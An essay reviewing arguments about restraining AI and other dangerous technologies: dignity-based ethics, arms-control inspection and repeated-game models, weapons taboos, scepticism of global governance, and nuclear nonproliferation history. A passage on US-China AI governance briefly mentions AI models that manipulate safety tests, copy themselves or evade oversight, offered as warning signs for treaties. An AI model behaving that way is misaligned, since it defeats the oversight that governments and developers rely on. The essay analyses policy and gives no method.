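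The fifth step is more convincing for AI because AI, unlike smallpox, might leave a successor that some people would welcome. The Declaration's signatories warn of "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark recalls a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon-based life. If digital minds would be worthy heirs, human extinction caused by them would be a smaller loss, and there would be less reason to slow down. Giving up the idea that humans have special moral worth could therefore weaken the case for restraint in AI, the field where writers such as Li and Wu most want people to give it up.

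### Vague, Western and too narrow?

*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda et al., 2025) objects that the word is vague and that people have invoked it on both sides of the same question. In the debate over assisted dying, for example, opponents say that dignity forbids killing a patient, while supporters campaign for "death with dignity". People may also invoke dignity both for and against autonomous weapons. Leo wants a ban because he believes a machine should never choose to take a human life. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers, and someone who values human life could support them for that reason.

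Defenders can reply that vagueness helped the Universal Declaration to pass, and that lawyers can write precise rules afterwards. This is a fair answer about reaching agreement but a poor one about compliance, because an inspector can't check a laboratory for respect for dignity. Someone has to turn the principle into a list of forbidden acts, and the principle won't always determine what belongs on it.

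A second complaint is that dignity and human rights reflect Western priorities. Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, warns that a human rights approach to AI may not transfer easily to non-Western settings, and that its supporters have neglected this problem. But he also worries that bad actors will use local culture as an excuse to violate important values. He wants to keep the human rights approach and build cultural values into it.

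The history partly supports the complaint. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. But Article 1 includes the word "conscience" partly because the Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, wanted to supplement "reason" with the Confucian idea of sensitivity to other people. The complaint has more force against the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories also demand protection for free speech and religious practice. Beijing is unlikely to accept those as terms of an AI treaty, so Küng's minimum would be easier to negotiate.

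Critics of anthropocentrism such as Coeckelbergh add that dignity leaves out animals and ecosystems. It need not, because humans can have special worth while other creatures have some worth too. UNESCO's recommendation covers effects on the environment and ecosystems, and Küng's text includes a call to protect animals and plants as well as people, although the critics are right that humans come first in both.

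Possible AI minds are harder to accommodate. Leo's position depends partly on the factual claim that machines experience nothing, which future evidence could count against. His worry about responsibility would remain even if he were wrong, since a company could still use a conscious machine to avoid responsibility. The Declaration's signatories are more cautious. They oppose legal personhood for AI, but they also say that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", which concedes that a machine might one day deserve it. Never building such a machine would be a demanding restraint on technology, and the signatories offer no guidance on how to treat one if somebody builds it anyway.

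### Where the two views really conflict

The two views hardly conflict over intelligence or safety from extinction. The Declaration's signatories believe in the special worth of humans, but they also think machines could surpass people and escape their control, so they want to prohibit superintelligence. They already accept the point of the cognitive argument, and it leads them to favor stricter rules.

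Machines may come to reason better than people, but that would not reduce the equal dignity that Article 1 attributes to everyone from birth. Although the article mentions reason, a newborn baby cannot reason at all, so equal dignity cannot depend on how well someone reasons.

The two camps differ on the moral and ecological argument, though they overlap even there. Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, where Blake and Gilman work, signed the Declaration. Both sides could support an agency that stops pandemics at their source. They would disagree when protecting the web of life seriously harmed people. Suppose the Planetary Atmospheric Steward's emissions limit kept a poor country from powering its hospitals. A defender of dignity would want an exemption, or money from richer countries, before enforcing the limit. Someone who puts habitability first might enforce it anyway.

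The sharpest conflict is over the status of AI. Li and Wu want humanity to treat AI as an equal, while Leo and the Declaration's signatories want the law to treat it as a tool. No treaty could do both, but governments could agree on Li and Wu's minimum safety requirements and leave AI's status undecided.

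## The case that restraint comes from interests, inspection and norms

Governments that agreed on minimum safety requirements for AI would still need to know whether their rivals were meeting them. Many arms control scholars start from that practical problem. Some explain restraint by interests and inspection alone, while others add that states have come to regard certain weapons as unacceptable.

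### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would often do better to agree on the likely outcome and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom do this. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting inspectors in. They want to know why so many states refuse inspections.

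Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how soldiers guard the base and what else they keep there. For a deal to work, inspection must therefore reveal enough to make secret cheating too risky, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also meet the security requirement, which means it can't reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

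Suppose inspectors must catch 60 per cent of violations to deter cheating, but any inspection that catches more than 40 per cent would reveal enough to leave the inspected country open to attack. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides. If engineers invent an instrument that lets inspectors catch 70 per cent without revealing other secrets, a deal becomes possible, even though neither government trusts the other any more than before.

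States can sometimes limit arms without inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm while the other watches, either from outside, with spies and satellites, or from inside, with the first state's help. Watching from outside is enough when the temptation to cheat is low, which depends on how quickly the state could arm and how much difference the new weapons would make. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching under a limit of zero warheads than under a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any.

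Naval treaties between the world wars fit this pattern. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told civilian from military production, as they had in defeated Germany. But British ministers feared that inspectors would also discover Britain's military weakness, the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing Britain could protect it.

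In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

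The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the 1980s, while negotiating a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could easily miss these missiles because their launchers were mobile. In the first round of talks the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round it proposed placing a sensor at a factory's exit that would detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, so the new inspection plan may not have been the only reason they reached agreement.

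Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending better inspection could have prevented. Still, their cases count against the claim that people must give up human exceptionalism. Saddam had good reason to fear that inspectors would help his enemies kill him, and giving up human exceptionalism would not have reduced that danger.

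Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying, if both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. Better sensors and a careful choice of what to inspect can also help. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have accepted a deal without it.

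Dual-use technology is harder to govern because states want to limit the weapon without losing the civilian benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dilemma. Between the wars, governments could in principle have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the ban would have enormously damaged the civilian economy.

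### How long cheating can stay hidden

Inspectors need not catch a cheat immediately. A simple repeated game, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how long they have. Two states face each other round after round, and a round might be a year. In each round, a state gets:

- *R* if both restrain themselves
- *P* if both race
- *T* if it secretly races while the other holds back

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. Each state cares somewhat less about the next round than about the present one, so it multiplies the next round's payoff by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* rounds. The other state then finds out and races too, so both get *P* from then on.

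A state that always complies gets *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). A cheat's payoffs add up to [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose *T* is 5, *R* is 3, *P* is 1 and *d* is 0.9. The right-hand side is then one half. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, complying is the better choice if cheating would stay hidden for six rounds, but not if it would stay hidden for seven. Complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 over the same period if hidden for six rounds and 30.9 if hidden for seven.

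Less patient governments need faster inspectors. If *d* falls to 0.8, restraint survives only three rounds. A government might give the future less weight because it expects to lose power soon or thinks the agreement will collapse anyway.

The threat of punishment also has to be believable. A state that punishes a cheat reduces its own payoff from 3 to 1, so it may be tempted to forgive and start again. If the cheat expects forgiveness, cheating becomes more attractive.

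Later punishment cannot deter cheating that brings a permanent win. Suppose a state that races in secret gains a lead that its rival can never close, and so gets 5 in every round for ever. Cheating is then worth 50, against 30 for restraint, whatever the rival does afterwards. Punishment can also fail without a permanent win. If the head start is large enough to leave the cheating state with 3 a round after discovery, as much as it would get from restraint, the right-hand side of the formula rises to 1. Because *d* is less than 1, cheating is then worth more than restraint even if it stays hidden for only one round.

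States can still reach an agreement when the prize for cheating would last forever, but only if inspectors would discover the cheating before it succeeded. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection reveals no other secrets, states can make a deal however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, the other side notices as soon as a state starts to arm and responds as it would have without a deal, so cheating only starts the open arms race that both sides wanted to avoid.

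### Agreement between rivals who distrust each other

Two arguments from late 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Root predicts mutual sabotage, but from a prisoner's dilemma that the two states play only once, so a state that cheats has no future cooperation to lose. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades risk losing that cooperation, but the risk restrains them only if cheating is detected soon enough.

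Martin and Kelly's first claim therefore needs support from their second. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that outsiders can verify and audit some kinds of limits on how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. If they are wrong about that, the fear of being cheated could still drive both governments to race.

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, accepts in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the distrust will last. She doubts that the two governments will soon agree about privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, but thinks they don't need to, because neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

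Wagman advises both sides to agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If they showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than the safeguards, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible, but she wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance becomes the better choice.

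In the repeated game, making cheating easier to detect reduces *k*, and punishing it more heavily reduces *P*. A heavier penalty has a limited effect. If *P* falls from 1 to 0 and the other original numbers stay the same, restraint survives eight rounds of hidden cheating instead of six. A heavier penalty also does not deter a state that expects to win permanently before anyone can punish it.

Checking for Wagman's warning signs again raises the problem that inspectors may see too much. A large increase in computing power may be visible from outside, like a battleship under construction. But to find out how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing, an inspector would need to look inside the company, and might learn methods that would help a rival. Wagman notes that independent evaluators inside companies would not settle whether one government can trust what the other reports.

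### What a taboo adds

The explanations so far treat the payoffs as fixed, as if every government knew what a weapon was worth and only had to decide whether it could get away with building or using it. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald ask how governments come to value weapons as they do. They argue that moral and legal bans have changed which weapons leaders consider usable at all, and that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why armies have so seldom used poison gas and nuclear weapons.

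At The Hague in 1899, delegates banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, largely because they didn't think the promise mattered much. Armies still used gas in the First World War, but later negotiators could use the 1899 declaration to present new bans as repeating an existing rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed on the Geneva Protocol of 1925 without that precedent.

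In the American debate over that protocol, Senator David Reed argued that gas was more humane than the alternatives. He said the ban would force soldiers to bayonet or blow up enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. When Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, its government did not argue that gas was humane. It admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and then said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. Although the norm did not stop Iraq from using gas, Price and Tannenwald take this response as a sign that it had grown stronger, because even a government that was breaking it no longer disputed that gas was especially inhumane.

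European states saw rules of war as a mark of "civilised" nations, and the norm against gas did not start from a humbler view of the human species or a belief in the equal dignity of all. The 1899 declaration bound its members only in wars with one another. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, it argued that Ethiopians had shown themselves unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. National pride can evidently support a norm of restraint while also excluding some people from its protection.

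Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, makes the companion argument about nuclear weapons. She defines the taboo as the belief that using them would be wrong, not the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The belief restrains leaders directly. It also leads people to class a small nuclear bomb as a "weapon of mass destruction" and a very large conventional bomb as an ordinary weapon. An unwelcome side effect is that weapons classed as acceptable attract less criticism. Price and Tannenwald give the example of fuel-air explosives, which American-led forces used against Iraqi troops in 1991 and which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast.

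### Telling a norm from fear

A state that leaves a weapon unused may think it wrong, fear retaliation or have no need of it. To separate these motives, Tannenwald chose four American wars in which the enemy could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991. She looked at how officials argued in private. If only material interests mattered, they should have discussed costs, targets and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo also influenced them, some should also have said that using the bomb would be wrong, or that other people would think so.

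She distinguishes between leaders who treat other people's disapproval only as a disadvantage to be weighed and leaders who share it. A State Department official was weighing it in November 1950 when he warned that atomic and conventional bombing might have identical military results, but that the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". In 1991 a senior official reportedly said of the nuclear option, "We just don't do things like that", which rejects the option without weighing its consequences.

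Tannenwald also notes that in 1945 the few officials who had doubts about dropping the bomb had to justify themselves, but by 1991 the burden was on anyone who wanted to use a nuclear weapon.

This evidence is stronger than the record of non-use alone, but it doesn't rule out fear as a reason for restraint. A president may worry about a wider war, or about encouraging other countries to build the bomb, even when the enemy has no nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had practical objections, including a small stockpile and a lack of suitable targets. Tannenwald accepts that such reasons mattered and claims only that they cannot explain the whole pattern. She answers the suspicion that officials' moral talk was insincere by pointing out that even those who wanted to get rid of the taboo believed it constrained them.

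A harder problem is that Price and Tannenwald treat some rival explanations as effects of the norm. They suggest, plausibly, that when an army was unprepared for gas warfare, this was partly because officers and politicians had never accepted gas as a normal weapon. But if unpreparedness, public opinion and doubts about a weapon's usefulness can all count as effects of the norm, it is hard to say what would prove the theory wrong.

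Evidence from many wars suggests that norms are weak without reciprocity. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the rules, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Lamberth and Scharre regard the nuclear taboo as one of the exceptions. They also find that complete bans hold up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Scholars from both camps could explain this, since a complete ban makes violations easier to recognise and the weapon easier to treat as shameful.

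Norms and inspection can reinforce each other, as the repeated game shows. If a government fears only public disgust, cheating hurts it only after exposure, which lowers *P*. If its own officials think the weapon is wrong, cheating is less attractive even while it stays secret, which lowers *T*. When *T* falls from 5 to 4 and the other original numbers stay the same, restraint can hold even if cheating would stay hidden for ten rounds instead of six. This gives inspectors more time to detect cheating, but officials still need some reason to think the weapon is wrong.

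### What each position predicts

The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties can be used to test these ideas, particularly because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Defenders of dignity mostly argue about what rules ought to rest on, so the table's prediction for them is inferred from their view. The last row previews the view of sceptics of global governance.

| Position | What the treaties should show | What would count against it |
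|---|---|---|
| People must give up human exceptionalism | Effective restraint came only after people changed their view of humanity | A treaty that worked without such a change |
| Rules should rest on human dignity | States keep bans best when people see the weapon as an offence against human worth | Such bans fare no better than others |
| Interests and inspection decide | States comply when cheating gains little or others can discover it quickly | States obey a ban that nobody can check on a weapon they badly want |
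| Norms matter too | Leaders reject a useful weapon even when the enemy cannot reply in kind | Leaders in that position weigh only costs and benefits |
| Global governance cannot work | Powerful states give up only what they do not need | A powerful state gives up a weapon it values and keeps its word |

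## The case that global governance is unworkable or dangerous

Some sceptics think powerful states will never accept rules that require large sacrifices, so inspectors and norms make little difference. Others worry more that global governance would succeed, because they think a body strong enough to stop a dangerous technology everywhere would itself be dangerous. A person can hold both views, expecting weak global rules to fail and strong ones to oppress people, but each needs its own evidence.

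### The arms control paradox

The strategist Colin Gray made the best-known case for the first view in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that the more reason states have to fight each other, the less interest they have in arms control. Bauer, who still finds arms control useful, sums up Gray's paradox as the claim that states can get arms control only when they don't need it.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025), by a former senior US Defense Department official, applies the paradox to Russia and China. Trachtenberg notes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France. It would like to restrain Russia and China, but he thinks both are arming to replace it as the leading power. A treaty that kept the military balance stable would preserve the order they want to end.

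Trachtenberg's main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would then see less need for a large offensive force. Instead, the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles able to destroy American forces came after the treaty. Trachtenberg thinks Moscow signed mainly to hold back American technology.

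The example partly weakens his argument. The growth in offensive missiles shows that American officials misjudged the treaty's side effects. It doesn't show that the Soviet Union broke the treaty, which limited defences. Trachtenberg also says the treaty prevented the United States from deploying defences he thinks it needed. If he is right, a treaty led a powerful state to give up something of military value, even if he considers that a mistake.

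The paradox also does not distinguish between wanting a weapon and wanting both sides to have it. Each state in the RAND table is tempted to race, but both would gain from a deal. Trachtenberg has to assume that Russia and China would prefer an open arms race to mutual restraint, presumably because they expect to win it. His evidence is their military build-ups and hostile statements, but governments that feared the United States might behave similarly.

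*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that seeking restraint can improve political relations between rivals as well as depend on them. It adds that this is harder now that several nuclear powers of unequal strength have to take part.

### Bans on weapons nobody wants

States may keep a ban only because they had little use for the weapon, so their good record could be misleading. In the repeated game of secret cheating, the original numbers make restraint the better choice only if cheating would stay hidden for no more than six rounds. If the weapon is nearly useless, so that cheating brings 3.1 a round instead of 5, that limit rises to 28 rounds. States would then comply for decades with hardly any inspection, and an observer might wrongly credit the treaty.

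But this argument can too easily explain any outcome. If states break a ban, a sceptic can say that treaties don't work, and if they keep it, that they never wanted the weapon. To test the claim, we need to know how much states valued the weapon before they banned it. Their spending, stockpiles and war plans are better evidence of this than what they said afterwards.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, cite weather modification as a case of successful restraint. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp say it seems to have curtailed further research. The United States had wanted the weapon enough to try it, but rain is hard to aim, so a sceptic could fairly answer that the armed forces gave up very little. Nuclear and chemical weapons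 are harder tests of restraint because armies built them in large numbers.

### Refusal and the spread of technology

At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026), but Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington refuses. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on AI governance, argues that nobody can separate the design of global institutions from the distribution of power.

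Trump's refusal is strong evidence that a general world regulator for AI is unworkable, at least while he is president. It is weaker evidence against narrow limits, because he reportedly accepted one that same month in an agreement with Xi on human involvement in military decisions.

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Lerner (2018) gives a more general reason to expect refusals. He argues that a global danger does not give every country the same reason to act. Moderate warming might help farmers in Russia and Canada, and people in Yakutsk, Siberia, where January temperatures average −38°C, may not see it as urgent. Even asteroids threaten countries unequally. Germany covers only about 0.07 per cent of the Earth's surface, so a direct hit there is unlikely, while countries with crowded coasts must also worry about tsunamis. An enormous volcanic eruption would threaten everyone,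 but nobody could prevent it. People could prevent a disaster caused by AI, but some countries have much to gain from developing AI.

Unequal stakes make agreement harder, but still possible. States reduced the gases that damage the ozone layer, as Sætra (2022) notes in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, though they have not done the same with the gases that cause climate change.

Lerner also doubts that anyone could police AI research, because individuals and small groups can do it cheaply and in secret. Developing the most advanced AI today, however, takes enormous computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this, and acknowledges that its plan may fail if progress stops depending on large computing resources. Another concern is that a country that broke the agreement while it still had its AI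 chips might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might delay such an attempt by a decade or more, but the proposal would keep both and rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The hardware could spread, better algorithms could keep appearing, or somebody could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks governments still have time but may not be able to tell when it has run out. Lerner's view of AI, even if wrong now, could therefore become correct later.

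### The dangers of a single authority

Lerner thinks global governance would be a mistake even if states could agree on it. In the biblical story of Babel, God divides the languages of people building a tower to heaven, and Lerner suspects the division did them good.

His first worry is that people in a single institution come to think alike. In 1983 Herbert Meyer, an aide to the director of the CIA, listed the Soviet Union's many problems and suggested that its end could be near. Hardly anyone agreed with him. A world body might ignore such a dissenter, and there would be no separate body to listen to him.

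Lerner also thinks duplicated effort makes us safer. If fifty people work on a problem in ten separate teams, each with a 10 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. He thinks fifty people working together would do considerably worse.

The same calculation can also be an argument against Lerner's position. If ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of letting a lethal pathogen escape, the chance that at least one of them will is also 65 per cent. Separate efforts help when only one has to succeed, as in finding a way to deflect an asteroid, but they are dangerous when a single failure could cause a disaster. Lerner's model of an effective national response is the Manhattan Project, which created nuclear weapons, one of the threats he wants governments to deal with.

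Lerner's objection about accountability is harder to answer. Voters can remove a democratic government, but nobody has settled whose votes would count in a global body. He thinks the vagueness of the word "governance" helps officials avoid that question. People who believed they were saving humanity might also override dissenters, and modern technology would make this easier. Lerner warns against overstating the danger, but he thinks an unaccountable global structure could itself be a global catastrophic risk.

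National accountability is also incomplete, however, because people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote on the risks that American or Chinese laboratories take with their lives.

For AI, Lerner would rather encourage scientists to adopt voluntary guidelines, as biologists did for genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Yet earlier in the same article he argues that scientists could easily evade or ignore such guidelines, especially when the rewards for doing so are enormous.

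### Emergency powers and the interests of humanity

Cremer and Kemp are concerned with "response risk", the harm that people may do while trying to prevent a catastrophe. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to strengthen their own authority. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons. The same fear justified unprecedented military secrecy, though Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons spreading.

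They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. That doesn't prove the provisions caused the deaths, because governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly in ways that measures of severity miss.

Their main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that if new technology made it easy to devastate civilisation, survival might require worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the organisations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as armed forces and giant technology companies, often control the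 surveillance too. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on an online forum, concludes that giving a global government such powers would probably increase the overall risk of existential catastrophe.

These examples are awkward for Lerner as well as Bostrom, because national governments committed the abuses that Cremer and Kemp describe. Cremer and Kemp also see some hope for restraint. They regard outright bans as a neglected option, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate on and approve proposed measures. This process might stop a democracy from overreacting, but it could not make a rival government keep a ban.

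In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would decide what humanity needs. They are responding to the scholar Nathan Sears's proposal to treat humanity's survival as a security problem, much as states treat their own. Scholars call this kind of move securitisation. Once people accept that something threatens their existence, leaders can justify exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry distinguish direct, looming threats from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. If every such risk justified exceptional measures, the emergency might never end.

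Hobson and Corry distrust the word "humanity". In the past, people who claimed to speak for civilisation excluded those they called savages, and talk of one endangered species can hide who creates the dangers and who is most exposed to them. They fear that existential security would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

Some cases fit their article's warning, though the article itself does not study cases. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had already suspended, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to others. Equal obligations would reduce the problem. An AI treaty that opened American and Chinese laboratories to the same inspectors would not simply extend either country's power, though the rest of the world might still see it as a monopoly shared by the two countries.

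### Narrow bans and world government

Most of these objections are about bodies with broad powers, and treaties with inspections are much narrower. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states make commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies them. Its inspectors need to account for uranium and plutonium, but they don't need to follow citizens or decide what other scientists may study.

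A ban on superintelligence might be more intrusive. The proposed agreement acknowledges that enforcing it at home could expand a government's power. It replies that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and that safeguards could probably prevent misuse, but this will not reassure anyone who objects to the existing surveillance. Its better argument is that whoever built superintelligence first might gain unrivalled power and make authoritarian rule permanent, so anyone who fears concentrated power has to compare the risks of the treaty with those of the race.

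Sætra openly accepts the concentration of power. He starts from Hobbes's view that governments exist to protect individuals from violent death. In his view, states have no value of their own, so people should want a world government if it would protect them better. As evidence that states are failing, he cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the environmental crisis, not AI. He admits that a world government might be neither liberal nor democratic. He also thinks that states are unlikely to create one by agreement, and that conquest would be too dangerous in a world with nuclear weapons. Even so, he wants people to look for a workable way to create one.

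This is a poor exchange if the aim is to keep individuals safe. If a world government turned on its subjects, they would have nowhere to flee and no other state to help them. Hobbes himself thought hostility between rulers caused less misery than the absence of government, because each ruler could still protect the work of his own subjects.

Blake and Gilman's planetary subsidiarity offers some protection, but only if someone other than the agency decides where its subject ends.

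### What would prove the sceptics wrong

A treaty would count against both kinds of sceptic if it met these conditions:

- It restrained something that armed forces had valued before the ban, as their budgets, stockpiles or war plans showed.
- Strong states kept it even though they could have broken it without much punishment.
- Inspectors could check it without general surveillance of the population.

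A ban that held only because governments watched everyone would disprove the claim that restraint is impossible but confirm the fear that it is oppressive. A ban on a useless weapon would not disprove either one.

Gray concluded that arms control can never work, so one treaty that met the first two conditions would prove him wrong. Trachtenberg and Lerner argue more from the aims of particular governments and the nature of particular dangers, so they could accept that such a treaty had worked and still doubt that the United States and China would manage the same with AI.

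## Nuclear weapons: what treaties restrained and what they did not

Governments have used treaties to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries and to limit the arsenals of countries that already have them.

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than experts expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant programme on nuclear risk, points out in the magazine Asterisk that almost every other invention of the 1940s, such as the jet engine and the electronic computer, has spread worldwide.

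### The bargain and the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. Its five recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, had all tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member must go without nuclear weapons and accept inspection of its nuclear industry. In return, members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

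The treaty was weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and several other countries with weapons programmes also stayed out for many years. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier.

It also leaves members free to enrich uranium and to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and both processes can make material for a bomb. A power station typically needs uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore runs a system of safeguards to check that material stays in peaceful use:

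1. The state declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each plant is laid out.
2. Plant operators keep accounts, which the agency checks. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships out 40, it should have 110 left. If a stocktake finds only 108, the agency has to decide whether measurement errors and residue in the pipes could explain the missing 2.
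3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras in storage areas, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors return to count, weigh and sample the material. They come most often where it could soon become a bomb, and the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium.
5. If the agency cannot resolve a problem, its board of 35 states can declare the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there.

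The monthly checks shorten the time that cheating can stay hidden, which is *k* in the repeated game.

Iraq exposed the weakness of the first step. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at the nuclear complex the inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned how far the work had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit special UN inspection teams, which destroyed the programme.

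The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that lets inspectors look for nuclear material and activities a state has not declared. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and relevant research. Inspectors can visit at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which are very hard to clean away. But the protocol is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has a reason to refuse it. About 140 states have accepted it.

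### North Korea and Iran

Inspectors did catch North Korea cheating. The country joined the treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. The country expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

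The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, so a state can learn to make bomb material as a member and then withdraw. Faster inspection would not have solved this problem in North Korea's case. Other governments had 14 years' warning before its first nuclear test, but none was willing to fight a war to prevent it, and aid and threats did not work for long.

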